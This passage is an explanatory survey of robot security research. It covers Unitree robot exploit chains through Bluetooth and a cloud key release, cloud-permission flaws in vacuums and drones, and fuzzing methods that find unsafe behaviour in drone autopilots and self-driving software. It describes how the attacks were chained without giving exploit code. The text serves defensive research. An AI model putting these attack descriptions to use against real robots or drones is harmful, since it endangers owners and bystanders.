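Testers can often trace a robot's cloud service through its phone app. They can decompile the app, or turn it back into roughly readable code, to see which servers it contacts and what it sends them. The app can't show how those servers decide whether to grant a request, so testers have to send some requests and check the responses.

In UniBLEed, anyone could connect to the G1 over Bluetooth without pairing, but the Wi-Fi setup functions required a secret key. Any nearby device could request an encrypted copy of the key from the robot, which only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt. The design seems reasonable because the encrypted copy is useless to a stranger as long as Unitree decrypts it only for the owner.

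Unitree's cloud service would decrypt a G1 robot's encrypted key for anyone with a Unitree account, which was free. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that the service checked that the request came from a valid account but not that the account owned the robot. A stranger could therefore stand near a G1, collect its encrypted key and have Unitree's server decrypt it.

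With the key, an attacker could use the Wi-Fi setup functions to move the robot onto another network. Root access required another flaw, a buffer overflow in the robot's Bluetooth program. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes more data than it has reserved space for and overwrites adjacent memory. By controlling what went into that memory, Laflamme made the program run a command as root.

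Operating systems place programs at random memory addresses to make such attacks unreliable. Laflamme found the right address using a separate flaw, CVE-2026-76639, which can also give an attacker root access by itself. The G1's chatbot accepted uploaded documents without properly checking their file names, so an attacker could save a file in a folder whose contents another program would run as root. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) lists two other weaknesses used in that attack: a service that passed outsiders' messages to the internal DDS network without authentication, and a fixed key that any program on the robot could read.

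The Bluetooth attack has the identifier CVE-2026-76640. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* describes the attack as needing no pairing or credentials. That is true of the robot, but the description omits the need for a cloud account. The advisory covers the G1 EDU, the education and research version, up to firmware 1.5.2. The title of Laflamme's write-up, as listed in the newsletter Novel Bits, claims root access on any G1 within Bluetooth range. The Hacker News, however, notes that Unitree sells the G1 and the G1 EDU as separate models and that nobody has confirmed the flaws in its other robots.

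Few of these techniques were new. Paganini notes that Laflamme relied on a decompiled Android app, firmware encryption that other researchers had already broken, and a decades-old type of memory bug. Much of the difficulty lay in combining them. Unitree broke the attack chain in July 2026 by adding the ownership check, so an attacker now needs an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier.

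### How one robot exposes a fleet

UniPwn relied on a built-in key shared across robots. Once someone had extracted it from one robot, it worked on all the others that shared it, and the maker could not revoke it without updating them all. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) reports that the Go2, G1, H1 and B2 share firmware, so all four also had the command-injection flaw.

UniBLEed, by contrast, required the attacker to obtain a separate key for each target. Individual keys normally prevent an attacker who steals one from accessing a whole fleet, but the cloud service released any robot's key to any account. Because the service was central, Unitree could block the attack for every robot at once by changing its own server.

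Shark's robot vacuums had a similar weakness. Each vacuum identified itself to the cloud service with a digital certificate, but the certificate's permissions were too broad. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., a researcher known as tokay0 bought two vacuums and used the certificate from one to control the other. On models with the necessary hardware, the researcher could also access the live camera feed, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

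Testing only two purchased vacuums avoided involving real customers, but it could not show how many other machines were at risk. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that tokay0 also monitored one region of the cloud service for a day and counted over 1.5 million serial numbers. Roughly 674,000 of those vacuums sent replies associated with the command feature, but nobody showed that all of them would have accepted a stranger's commands.

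In a 2025 talk abstract published by CCC, the German hacker association, Qu, Xu and Xiao say they used a flaw in Unitree's cloud management to take over any G1 connected to the internet. An attack through the cloud can reach robots in other countries, while a Bluetooth attack normally needs a person or device nearby.

IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that Makris and Finisterre called UniPwn "wormable", meaning that an infected robot could find others in Bluetooth range and infect them without human help. Laflamme made the same claim for UniBLEed and tested it on two G1 robots in one room. The test supports the claim that one G1 can attack another, but it is weak evidence of how an attack would spread through a warehouse of fifty, where some would be switched off, out of range or running different firmware. The version Laflamme tested needed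 Unitree's cloud to release the next robot's key, so the July fix also stopped it from spreading between robots.

### The same flaws as in 2017

The best early comparison is *Hacking Robots Before Skynet* (Cerrudo and Apa, 2017), a survey for the security firm IOActive. It found nearly 50 vulnerabilities in technology from six makers of home, business and industrial robots. IOActive says the testing took six months. Cerrudo and Apa could not get all the robots because of high prices and shipping restrictions, so they concentrated on phone apps, operating systems and firmware they could obtain separately.

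| Type of flaw | 2017 survey | Examples from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | Important services on some robots needed no password | Vision 60 administration page, Go2 internal messages |
| Shared secrets | Robots of the same model had the same default password | Bluetooth key in several Unitree models, server login in Hookii lawnmowers |
| Unprotected updates | Most robots did not properly restrict who could update them | HOBOT window cleaner accepted unsigned firmware |
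| Excessive cloud permissions | Not listed; the cloud problems concerned unencrypted data | Unitree released keys to non-owners, Shark vacuums could command one another |

Three of the four types were already common in 2017. IOActive, looking back in 2026, calls the classes of vulnerability "identical". The main difference is that makers are connecting more robots to central cloud services, where a mistake in one permission can affect far more machines than a weak password on a single robot.

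The totals can't show whether robots have become safer, because the tests covered different products with different methods. The 2017 survey was a broad first look and, by its own account, not a deep audit, while an AI agent found 38 flaws in just three consumer robots in 2026. Some makers also improved. In a follow-up on industrial arms, IOActive (2017) reported that Rethink Robotics appeared to have patched the major problems in its Baxter and Sawyer robots in the same month as the survey.

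Cerrudo and Apa said the security was weak because robots often began as research projects, whose designers had little reason to keep strangers out, and companies then sold them without adding protection. Unitree's history fits this account. According to INCIBE's record of the UniPwn flaw, all Unitree models use firmware derived from the code of MIT Cheetah, a university research robot.

### When missing authentication is a setting

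The PX4 flaw CVE-2026-1579 lets anyone with access to a drone's MAVLink link send it commands, unless the operator has switched on message signing. Its official classification is "missing authentication for critical function", and CISA issued advisory ICSA-26-090-02 on it. In the MITRE record, CISA assesses that an attacker could automate the attack and gain total control of the affected software, but it lists no known exploitation.

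The argument against calling this a flaw in PX4 is that operators can already prevent the attack by following PX4's published instructions for message signing and for securing a drone more generally. VPN Central's *Critical PX4 autopilot flaw could let attackers send shell commands to drones* notes that attackers can take over a drone only if they have access to the link and signing is off. The version named in the advisory is also a software-in-the-loop build, meant for simulation, although the default that the advisory describes is part of MAVLink itself.

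The default is arguably a flaw, because operators often leave defaults alone and this one exposes the drone's console as well as its flight commands. Cerrudo and Apa counted weak default settings as vulnerabilities in 2017, though some of the features they criticised could not easily be disabled or protected, whereas PX4's operators can change this default.

Laflamme reports that Unitree will probably leave the DDS flaw unfixed in the EDU version of the Go2 because of the nature and requirements of that product. Researchers may want to send their own programs to the robot dog, and a fix that keeps intruders out could make that harder.

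If a delivery company flies its drones with message signing off, anyone who reaches the link can command them, whether the fault lies with PX4 or with the company. A useful test therefore covers the drone both as the maker ships it and as the operator flies it, and records whether signing was on. It should also check the signing keys. A key shared by every drone may stop casual intruders, but anyone who recovers it from one crashed drone could command the rest.

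### What root access does not prove

Root access does not prove that an attacker can make the robot perform a chosen movement. To walk a G1 across a room, an intruder would have to find the right program and command or replace it, while keeping the robot balanced. A careless change might just make the robot fall. A fall can also hurt somebody, but testing for it is different from testing whether an attacker can make the robot walk towards a particular person.

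Laflamme gained root access to the computer that controls the G1's movement, which brings an attacker much closer to the motors than access to a separate camera computer would. Paganini quotes Laflamme's warning that an intruder could disable collision detection or tamper with the movement software of the robot, which weighs about 90 pounds. Both are plausible with root access, but the accounts of UniBLEed describe them as possible attacks, not as something Laflamme demonstrated.

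An intruder doesn't always need root access to control a robot's movement. On the Vision 60, an intruder could steer through the robot's own control system, whose software would handle balance as it does for the real operator. This is a more direct way to control movement than having root access to a computer whose programs the intruder doesn't understand. A tester who finds root access should therefore also check whether an intruder can use the maker's ordinary movement commands.

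The same caution applies to the new database of robot flaws. Its compilers judged that 81 of the 255 robot-specific records could seriously affect physical safety, but they stress that this is their own analysis, not a count of proven attacks.

### Why Unitree appears so often

At least six sets of findings about Unitree's robots appeared between September 2025 and October 2026. They include UniPwn, UniBLEed, the Alias Robotics study, the CCC talk and Laflamme's work on the Go2. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) describes another command-injection flaw in the Go2, published on 24 October 2026 with a severity score of 9.4.

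This doesn't mean that Unitree's robots are the least secure, since they are also comparatively cheap and easy to buy. Laflamme noted in February 2026 that Unitree's humanoids had gone on sale through Amazon. Two researchers could share the cost of a Go2 and spend a week attacking it. They also had the hobbyists' tools and the earlier UniPwn work, which let them skip much of the initial inspection. Each published flaw makes the next study of the same robot easier, while researchers who choose an unfamiliar robot have to do that inspection themselves, starting by opening the case.

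The number of published flaws in a robot therefore depends partly on how much attention testers have given it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues considered the G1's security much more mature than the industry average, even though they found serious problems in it. A more expensive robot that its maker only leases to selected customers may have no published flaws because no independent tester has been able to open one. The Vision 60 findings suggest that even a robot sold to specialised military buyers may have no password on its administration page.

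## Searching drone flight software for unsafe behaviour

An intruder on a drone's command link can send it messages, and a tester has to find out which ones would make it fall. An order to stop the motors obviously would. A small, seemingly harmless change to a setting may also leave the drone unable to recover from a sharp turn. Researchers search for these less obvious failures by fuzzing the autopilot in software-in-the-loop simulation.

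Ordinary fuzzers, such as AFL and libFuzzer, favour inputs that reach new code, and they report a bug only when the program crashes or misuses its memory. *PGFUZZ* (Kim, Ozmen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a flaw they would miss. An autopilot must start its failsafe when the engine gets hotter than 100°C, but the programmer forgets that the sensor reports Fahrenheit. The failsafe then starts at 100°F, or about 38°C, and interrupts a flight with a healthy engine. The program keeps running and its memory is intact, so the fuzzer reports nothing.

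Watching for software crashes can reveal many bugs. Of the 156 bugs that Kim, Ozmen and colleagues found in three autopilots, 90 crashed the software, mostly because it accepted a setting outside the documented range and then hit an arithmetic error. The other 66 left the software running while the drone hit the ground, wobbled or violated its safety rules.

### Too many inputs and no clear sign of failure

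Version 4.0.3 of ArduPilot had 1,140 adjustable settings, called parameters, and accepted 58 commands. Its simulator could also vary 168 environmental factors, such as wind. Testing ten values of each setting, one setting at a time, would take 11,400 flights. Testing every combination of ten values for each pair of settings would take about 65 million. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *UAVConfigFuzzer*, found that a short PX4 mission took about 28 seconds to simulate even at the highest useful speed. At that rate, one computer would need almost 58 years to test all the pairs.

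Random sampling doesn't solve the problem. When Kim, Ozmen and colleagues chose inputs at random from the full range, all 36 bugs they found were software crashes.

A fuzzer also needs a test oracle. A vertical speed of 3 metres per second is normal in a climb but a failure if the pilot has told the drone to hold its altitude. The oracle therefore has to take account of what the drone is supposed to be doing, and the methods differ mainly in where they get that information.

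### Watching for a loss of control

RVFuzzer gets it from the autopilot's own control loops, by comparing each loop's target with the measured value. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *RVFUZZER*, average the gap between the two over a short period:

deviation = (1/w) × ∫ |target − measurement| dt

Here w is the length of the period. If a drone stays two metres from its target position throughout, the deviation is two metres. RVFuzzer reports a failure when the deviation exceeds a threshold that the researchers set by experiment for each kind of movement. A control loop can follow a wrong target perfectly, so RVFuzzer separately checks whether the targets still match the mission.

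RVFuzzer chooses inputs by binary search. To find the highest safe value for a setting, it starts with the default and the maximum, then flies the simulated drone with the value halfway between them. If the drone loses control, the highest safe value must be lower, so RVFuzzer discards the upper half of the range. Otherwise it discards the lower half. It repeats this until it has found the highest safe value, then looks for the lowest in the same way.

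A second round of tests moves related settings to their limits, because a value may be safe only alongside the defaults. For PX4's maximum pitch rate, which limits how fast the drone can tip forwards or backwards, only 0.4% of the documented range caused trouble when the other settings were at their defaults. With the others at their extremes, 88.1% did. Wind can have a similar effect. Every documented value of ArduPilot's maximum lean angle was safe in calm air, but about 13% of the range failed in strong wind because the drone could not lean far enough to resist it.

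RVFuzzer found 89 bugs in ArduPilot and PX4. In 63 cases, the autopilot accepted dangerous values outside the documented range, and in the other 26 the documented range included dangerous values. One ArduPilot bug was in the command to change the drone's speed. The software was supposed to reject any new speed below a minimum, but it checked the current speed instead. An attacker could slow a delivery drone to 0.2 metres per second, and the operator could not speed it up again because its current speed was below the minimum. The developers fixed this by checking the new speed.

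The binary search assumes that once a value causes instability, more extreme values will too. This is often true, but the search can easily miss exceptions. PGFuzz found an ArduPilot filter setting that was safe at zero and at its default of two, but made the drone crash at a value just above zero. Zhou and colleagues found that in PX4, a horizontal speed limit of exactly zero left the drone stuck, while nearby values on both sides worked.

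*ConTest* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) bases its oracle on a Lyapunov function, a tool from control theory. Like the height of a ball above the bottom of a bowl, the function is zero when the drone is in the desired state and positive otherwise. If the controller is stable, the value keeps falling until the drone settles. If the value keeps rising, the controller is driving the drone away from its target.

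The position loop described earlier, which commands a velocity of K times the position error e, is a simple example, with V = e² as the Lyapunov function. If the drone flies at exactly the commanded velocity, V changes at a rate of −2Ke². With an error of 4 metres and a K of 0.5 per second, V is 16 and is falling at 16 per second, so the drone is approaching its target. If someone could make K negative, V would rise and the drone would fly away from the target. Real controllers are harder to analyse because motors take time to respond, and a K that is too high can make the drone overshoot further each time.

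ConTest uses Lyapunov functions both to detect failures and to choose the next inputs. It found 253 bugs in which ArduPilot and PX4 accepted input they should have rejected, and 58 of these bugs were new. Its mathematical guarantee about how effectively it finds bugs holds only if the errors in its model of the drone stay within known bounds.

### Checking written rules

A drone can be stable and on course while doing something dangerous, such as opening its parachute during a climb. PGFuzz looks for such failures by checking the drone's behaviour against written rules called policies. Its developers took 56 policies from the manuals and code comments of three open-source autopilots, ArduPilot, PX4 and Paparazzi. Two of the researchers spent about 13 hours in total finding the policies and writing them as formulas.

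The formulas use metric temporal logic, which adds time to ordinary logic through terms such as "always" and "within k seconds". For example, one PX4 policy requires the GPS failsafe to start if the drone loses GPS for longer than a configured delay. For each policy, PGFuzz identifies which inputs can affect the values in the formula by tracing settings through the source code and trying commands in the simulator to see what changes. This left it with only 209 of 1,140 ArduPilot settings to vary.

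Kim, Ozmen and colleagues illustrate the search with a simplified parachute policy. The drone must never open its parachute while it is in one of two aerobatic modes, called FLIP and ACRO, or while it is climbing. PGFuzz turns each part of the policy into a number:

- P1 is 1 if the parachute is open and −1 if it is not.
- P2 is 1 if the drone is in an aerobatic mode and −1 if it is not.
- P3 is the change in altitude since the previous step, divided by the current altitude.

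It then combines them:

result = −1 × min(P1, max(P2, P3))

Taking the maximum works like "or", and taking the minimum works like "and". A negative result therefore means the parachute is open and the drone is either in an aerobatic mode or climbing, which violates the policy.

| Step | Altitude | Parachute | P1 | P2 | P3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 m | closed | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
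| 2 | 100 m | closed | −1 | −1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 3 | 110 m | closed | −1 | −1 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 4 | 112 m | open | 1 | −1 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

PGFuzz raises the motor speed after the first step, and the drone climbs to 100 metres. P3 rises from 0 to 0.1, so PGFuzz saves that motor speed and uses it again, which takes the drone to 110 metres. PGFuzz then happens to choose the command that opens the parachute. At the next step the drone is at 112 metres, so P3 is 2 ÷ 112, or about 0.02. The larger of P2 and P3 is 0.02, and the smaller of that and P1 is also 0.02. Multiplying by −1 gives −0.02.

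The result stays at 1 while the parachute is closed, so it alone doesn't show that climbing brings the drone closer to a violation. PGFuzz therefore also tracks the three parts separately. Any measured rise in altitude with the parachute open counts as a climb, so PGFuzz first smooths the altitude readings to avoid false alarms from gusts and sensor noise.

ArduPilot's manual listed four conditions for opening the parachute, but when an operator opened it by hand, the software checked only that the drone was above the minimum altitude. In simulation, a drone that opened its parachute during a flip lost control and hit the ground.

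Another bug prevented PX4 from starting its GPS failsafe in some flight modes if the delay was set to a negative number. The developers had removed a check for this while rewriting the failsafe code. Without GPS, the simulated drone drifted up to 70 metres off course.

The quality of the results depends on the rules. Kim, Ozmen and colleagues write the engine-temperature rule as "if the temperature is above 100°C, the failsafe is on". An autopilot that starts the failsafe at 38°C doesn't break that rule, so catching the Fahrenheit mistake would require another rule that forbids the failsafe when the engine is cool. Manuals can be wrong too. Zhou and colleagues compared the user guide's limits for 19 PX4 settings with those in the code and found that both the upper and lower limits matched for only two. They explain that the guide often gives recommended values instead of the limits that the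 software enforces.

### Tracing suspicious calculations

A drone should reach a waypoint before recording it as reached, a requirement that can seem too obvious to write down. *ADGFUZZ* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an ArduPilot bug that violated it. The software moves an imaginary point along the planned route, makes the drone follow it, and marks each waypoint as reached when the point gets there. One line of code kept the point moving at no less than 10% of its normal rate, so in a strong wind the point could reach a waypoint while the drone was still hundreds of metres away. The developers fixed the bug by lowering the minimum to zero, so the point can stop until the drone catches up.

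To see how common such mistakes are, the researchers examined 819 ArduPilot issues labelled "BUG" between January 2015 and January 2025. After removing display faults, compilation errors and other unrelated problems, they had 207 defects in the software's logic. Developers fixed 58 of these (28%) by correcting an assignment, a line of code that calculates a value and stores it in a variable, and 111 by adding or removing logic. ADGFuzz therefore targets a substantial minority of the known defects. Wang, Zheng and colleagues say that developers caught most of the others before release and that testing would be unlikely to find them.

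ADGFuzz builds a dependency graph, starting from a variable such as the one that records whether the drone has reached its waypoint. It finds the variables used to calculate that one, then the variables used to calculate those, until it reaches values that the function does not calculate itself. ADGFuzz then matches the names at the ends of the graph with the names of settings, commands and environmental factors. For example, it matches a variable for the waypoint's radius with the setting for that radius. It uses a list of synonyms to link words such as "velocity" and "speed". The researchers also used a language model to pick out related physical quantities, such as lean angle and acceleration, from comments in the code.

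Each graph produces a small group of inputs that probably affect the same calculation. Matching by name is imprecise, but when two of the researchers checked 150 groups by hand, they judged 131 to be accurate. ADGFuzz gives each group a score:

score = log₂(N + 1) + log₂(1 + M)

N is the number of intermediate variables in the graph. M is higher when more words in the variable names match inputs and when fewer inputs share those words. A graph with seven intermediate variables gets 3 points from the first part, since log₂(8) = 3. ADGFuzz tests high-scoring groups more often, but it lowers a group's score as it tests that group, so that it also tests the others. In 24-hour runs on a simulated multicopter, it found 60 bugs this way, compared with 42 when it chose groups at random.

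ADGFuzz's oracle is much simpler than PGFuzz's. It reports a failure if the drone crashes to the ground, moves away from its next waypoint for several seconds, or stops sending the regular "heartbeat" message that shows its software is running. The test routes include many turns, because a drone blown along a straight route might not appear to be off course until it reaches the next waypoint.

ADGFuzz found 87 bugs in ArduPilot's software for multicopters, fixed-wing aircraft and ground vehicles. Of these, 26 made an aircraft crash, 15 sent a vehicle off course and 46 crashed the software. The researchers classed 78 of the 87 as new. Their conference slides mention another 35 bugs in PX4.

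One of the ground crashes required two settings to be wrong at once, though both were within their documented ranges. ArduPilot strengthens its motor commands to compensate for a draining battery. If the setting for the battery's maximum voltage is too high, ArduPilot overcompensates, and the corrections meant to keep the drone level can cancel one motor's thrust. That motor then receives only the configured minimum signal. If the minimum is also too low, the motor's controller treats the signal as lost and stops the motor. Neither setting caused a problem alone, so a tester who varied one at a time would have missed the bug.

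### Testing the planned path alone

UAVConfigFuzzer saves time by leaving out most of the simulation. PX4's planned path is a series of setpoints, the positions and speeds that the drone should have at each moment. Zhou and colleagues extracted the code that generates these setpoints and ran it separately. The extracted code took 27 milliseconds to process a mission that took 28 seconds in the simulator. At that speed, the 65 million pair tests would take about 20 days instead of almost 58 years. The method works only for settings that affect the planned path.

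The oracle compares the planned path with the mission and checks for sudden vertical acceleration, setpoints far from the straight lines between waypoints, and paths that stop or never finish. UAVConfigFuzzer then runs the suspicious cases in the full simulator. It found 14 settings with dangerous values, including five that RVFuzzer missed.

The shortcut assumes there is no wind and the drone follows its planned path perfectly, so it can't detect a controller that shakes the drone apart while trying to follow a sensible path, the kind of fault RVFuzzer finds best. UAVConfigFuzzer is more useful as a quick first filter than as a replacement for simulation.

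### Changing modes at the wrong moment

On many drones, a separate mission program runs on top of the autopilot, and a human pilot can override both. Even if each works correctly alone, failures can occur when control passes from one to another. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) presents SaFUZZ, a fuzzer that tests these handovers on small drones that use PX4.

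Experts first list the hazards, such as a failsafe that does not start or a pilot who takes over with the throttle in the wrong position. They then specify which flight modes, mission stages, weather conditions and delays to combine. SaFUZZ flies a simulated mission, waits until the drone is in the chosen mode and stage, and injects an event such as the pilot switching modes.

A drone can complete its mission and still fail these tests. If the pilot switches to position control, the drone should hover and wait for instructions, so continuing to its destination is a failure. SaFUZZ's oracle is a decision tree that classifies each run as pass, fail or invalid. A run is invalid if the intended situation never arose, for example because the delay was so long that the drone had already moved on to the next stage. Without the invalid category, a badly timed test could be counted as a pass.

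One set of tests switched the drone to position control during take-off, with 20 runs for each range of delays:

| Delay before the switch | Runs that failed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 to 1 second | 100% |
| 1 to 5 seconds | 65% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 0% |

The delay mattered because it determined which mode the drone was in when the switch arrived. In the middle range of delays, every failure happened while the autopilot was still in its standard stabilised mode. Once the drone had entered the mode in which it takes commands from the mission program, the same switch worked every time. A tester who tried the switch only once, six seconds into the take-off, would have concluded that it was safe.

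### Why the totals can't be compared

| Method | What counts as a failure | Reported | New | Developers' response at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVFuzzer (2019) | Drone departs from its control targets or mission | 89 | 87 | 8 confirmed, 7 of them fixed |
| PGFuzz (2021) | Drone breaks a written policy | 156 | 156 | 106 acknowledged, 9 of them fixed |
| ConTest (2025) | Lyapunov function indicates instability | 253 | 58 | 54 acknowledged |
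| ADGFuzz (2026) | Ground crash, wrong course or lost heartbeat | 87 | 78 | 16 confirmed for fixing |
| UAVConfigFuzzer (2026) | Planned path departs from the mission | 14 | 5 missed by RVFuzzer | Acknowledged |

These totals are not a sound basis for ranking the methods, because the researchers counted bugs differently. RVFuzzer's 89 bugs affect only 63 settings, since a setting counts twice if both its documented range and the software's check are wrong. PGFuzz counts each missing range check as a separate bug, so 82 of its 103 ArduPilot bugs violate a single policy, which requires the autopilot to keep sending its heartbeat.

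ADGFuzz found 60 bugs in multicopters, 54 in fixed-wing aircraft and 42 in ground vehicles. The total is 156, the same as PGFuzz's, but Wang, Zheng and colleagues counted a bug only once if the same input triggered it in several vehicles, which left 87. Of these 87 bugs, 42 depend on settings that exist only in the simulator.

The autopilots also changed between studies. RVFuzzer tested PX4 1.8, PGFuzz tested 1.9 and UAVConfigFuzzer tested 1.15, so a later tool might find fewer bugs because developers had already fixed some.

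Direct comparisons between the tools are often less reliable than they seem. Kim, Ozmen and colleagues say that only PGFuzz could find 128 of its 156 bugs, but they relied on RVFuzzer's developers to tell them which bugs their tool could detect. Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared their results with PGFuzz's published bug reports and found eight bugs in common. A fair comparison would run every tool on the same software version for the same computing time, then count how many separate code changes were needed to fix what each one found. Still, the small overlap suggests that the methods complement one another, which is a good reason to run more than one.

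### What developers' responses suggest

Developers acknowledged 68% of PGFuzz's bugs but had confirmed only 9% of RVFuzzer's new ones when its paper appeared. Kim, Kim and colleagues say the rest were still under review, so the low figure doesn't show that most of RVFuzzer's reports were wrong. They say these bugs take longer to check than memory errors because developers have to try different vehicles and conditions. Response rates also depend on who receives the reports. Paparazzi's developers had acknowledged none of the 17 bugs that PGFuzz's team reported to them.

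Developers acknowledged 106 of the bugs that PGFuzz found. They had fixed 9 and planned to fix another 26, but had not agreed to fix the other 71. Those 71 were software crashes in ArduPilot caused by settings outside their documented ranges. ArduPilot's developers said that users were responsible for choosing safe values, and that checking every setting could use too much of the limited memory on small flight computers.

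The memory argument was reasonable for the smallest boards, but the decision left a class of bugs in place. Five years later, more than half of the bugs ADGFuzz found were software crashes, and its developers again said missing range checks made such crashes easy to trigger. Where memory is short, the ground station could check the values before sending them. That would catch an operator's typing mistake, but an attacker could bypass the check by sending messages directly to the drone.

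### When a bug that needs the operator's access is a vulnerability

Most of these bugs can be triggered only by someone who can already change the drone's settings or send it commands. Of the 156 bugs PGFuzz found, 120 require only changes to settings. PGFuzz assumes that an attacker could impersonate the ground station, tamper with the settings before take-off or be a dishonest operator. Impersonation is realistic on a MAVLink connection without message signing. If signing is on and the keys are safe, the remaining risks are mainly insiders and honest mistakes.

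An attacker with an operator's access could order the drone to land or stop its motors without exploiting a subtle bug. Kim, Ozmen and colleagues argue that monitoring software can easily spot and block such orders, whereas a slightly unusual setting looks innocent. Kim, Kim and colleagues add that a dishonest operator who used a value from the documented range could claim to have followed the manual, but they concede that an insider working alone could hijack a drone without using any bug.

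Stealth helps an attacker only if the operator has defences to evade. If nobody monitors the link, these bugs add little to what the attacker can already do. But if a delivery company's system blocks shutdown commands in flight and still allows changes to settings, a setting that makes the drone fall bypasses that protection and can reasonably be called a vulnerability. The same is true if a maintenance worker can change a setting that brings the drone down during a sharp manoeuvre days later, when the worker no longer has access to it.

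A useful bug report states what access the attacker needs and what the bug lets them do beyond what that access already allows. A bug that gives the attacker nothing new may still deserve a fix, because an honest operator could accidentally enter the value that triggers it. Only two of the bugs PGFuzz found depended on environmental conditions alone, with no setting or command needed. An outsider could exploit such a bug without access to the drone's controls, but would have to create those conditions or wait for them.

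## Searching for traffic situations that make self-driving cars fail

Drone fuzzers mostly vary settings and commands, so an attacker usually needs some access to the drone to exploit the flaws these tools find. A self-driving car takes much of its input from its surroundings, so a test case describes a whole scene, including a stretch of road, a route, the weather, and the movements of every other vehicle and pedestrian. Anyone who drives or walks near the car controls part of that input without needing access to the car's systems.

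The outcome is also harder to judge. If another driver hits a car from behind at a red light, the car that was hit is not at fault. The test oracle can detect collisions and traffic violations, but someone still has to decide whether the car under test should have avoided them.

### How DriveFuzz searches

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *DriveFuzz*, describe an early tool whose basic loop is still common. It works as follows:

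1. Describe a scene as a list of values, starting with an empty road in sunny weather that the car has already driven successfully.
2. Add a vehicle, a pedestrian or a slippery puddle.
3. Make several variants by changing the new item's position, speed or size, or by changing the weather.
4. Run each variant in CARLA, a driving simulator, with the complete driving software in control.
5. Save the scene if the car collides, speeds, leaves its lane, runs a red light or stands still for more than 60 seconds without a legitimate reason.
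6. If nothing went wrong, score how badly the car drove in each variant, keep the worst one and return to step 2.

The driving-quality score starts at zero and falls with each sign of rough driving:

score = −(A + B + T + O + U + c/d)

A, B and T count the moments of hard acceleration, hard braking and hard turning. O and U count the moments when the car turned more or less sharply than its steering angle should have produced. The smallest distance to another road user is d, and c is an adjustable weight. With c set to 1 and distances in metres, a car that brakes hard for four frames of the simulation and passes half a metre from a pedestrian scores −(4 + 2), or −6. A car that drives smoothly and stays five metres away scores −0.2. DriveFuzz keeps the first scene and adds something else to it.

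DriveFuzz found 33 new bugs in a week of running. Seventeen were in Autoware, an open-source driving system that carmakers and universities use, and 13 were in Behavior Agent, a simpler driver supplied with CARLA. The other three were in CARLA itself. Developers had confirmed ten of the 33 bugs by publication.

One Autoware bug involved two small mistakes in different programs. The perception software measured the distance to an obstacle from the centre of the car, and the planner also did not account for the car's size, so a corner of the bumper could hit an object during a turn. This could happen only if the object was within a 66-centimetre range of positions. In another case, Autoware detected a vehicle cutting in front of it, but the planner ignored that vehicle.

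Kim, Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who can only move ordinary objects or vehicles, or lure the car to a suitable place. They exclude false lidar signals and altered traffic signs. From simulations, they judge that such an attacker could reliably exploit 28 of the 30 bugs in the driving systems, and they leave tests on a real car for later.

In six-hour runs on Autoware, DriveFuzz found an average of 19 failures with the score and 10 without it. But all 19 came from the same three bugs, and two of those bugs were that Autoware did not respond to vehicles approaching from the side or from behind. A carmaker could reasonably argue that many of those crashes were the other driver's fault.

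### Learning which scenes to try

Each DriveFuzz run took about 150 seconds, and the simulator used 94% of that time, so it helps to skip scenes that are unlikely to cause trouble. Zhong, Kaiser and Ray (2021), in *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an earlier tool, AutoFuzz, that trains a neural network on the results of previous runs to predict whether a new scene will cause a new violation. Before simulating the most promising scenes, AutoFuzz adjusts the less certain ones among them to raise the network's prediction, then corrects any values that break the rules for a valid scene, such as a minimum distance between cars.

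Across four driving systems, AutoFuzz found on average 10% to 39% more unique violations per scenario than the best rival method. It counts two violations as unique if their scene settings differ by more than a chosen amount. This removes near-duplicates, but one bug can still produce many "unique" violations.

More recent work tries to find more kinds of crash. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, tested Apollo, the open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. They noticed that AV-Fuzzer, an older tool that favors scenes in which vehicles come close together, kept finding the same kind of crash. Their method first looks for conflicts, in which two vehicles reach the same place within three seconds of each other. It then picks the scene with the most conflicts and changes the other vehicles' speeds to turn those conflicts into collisions.

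Each method ran 1,600 simulated scenes on a straight road, and the researchers repeated this three times. They sorted the crashes into types by how the vehicles moved:

| Method | Average collisions per run | Average types of collision |
|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 302 | 5 |
| MOSAT | 266 | 9 |
| Conflict search | 310 | 11 |

AV-Fuzzer and conflict search found almost the same number of collisions, but conflict search found twice as many types. One error in the planner could cause several types of collision, so the number of types isn't a count of bugs.

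The tests used Apollo 7.0 and a 2021 release of the LGSVL simulator. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) also chose Apollo 7.0, citing its prominence and its use in many earlier studies. Using the same version makes methods easier to compare, but the results may not apply to the software that Baidu runs today.

Other researchers now test end-to-end models, which turn sensor data directly into a planned path. *Driving in Corner Case* (Geng et al., 2025) tested two widely studied ones, UniAD and VAD. Both passed in ordinary traffic but did noticeably worse when surrounding vehicles behaved adversarially, and VAD crashed at an intersection.

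Such crashes aren't necessarily rare, and even a simple search tool can find them when a model often fails in ordinary traffic. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that recreates real traffic in simulation, UniAD, the best of five end-to-end models, successfully completed only 47% of its runs.

### Lawful driving that provokes a crash

In an adversarial manoeuvre, another vehicle drives lawfully but in a way that provokes a crash. In one crash that Chen and colleagues found, for example, a car began to merge and then turned back, and Apollo did not slow down in time.

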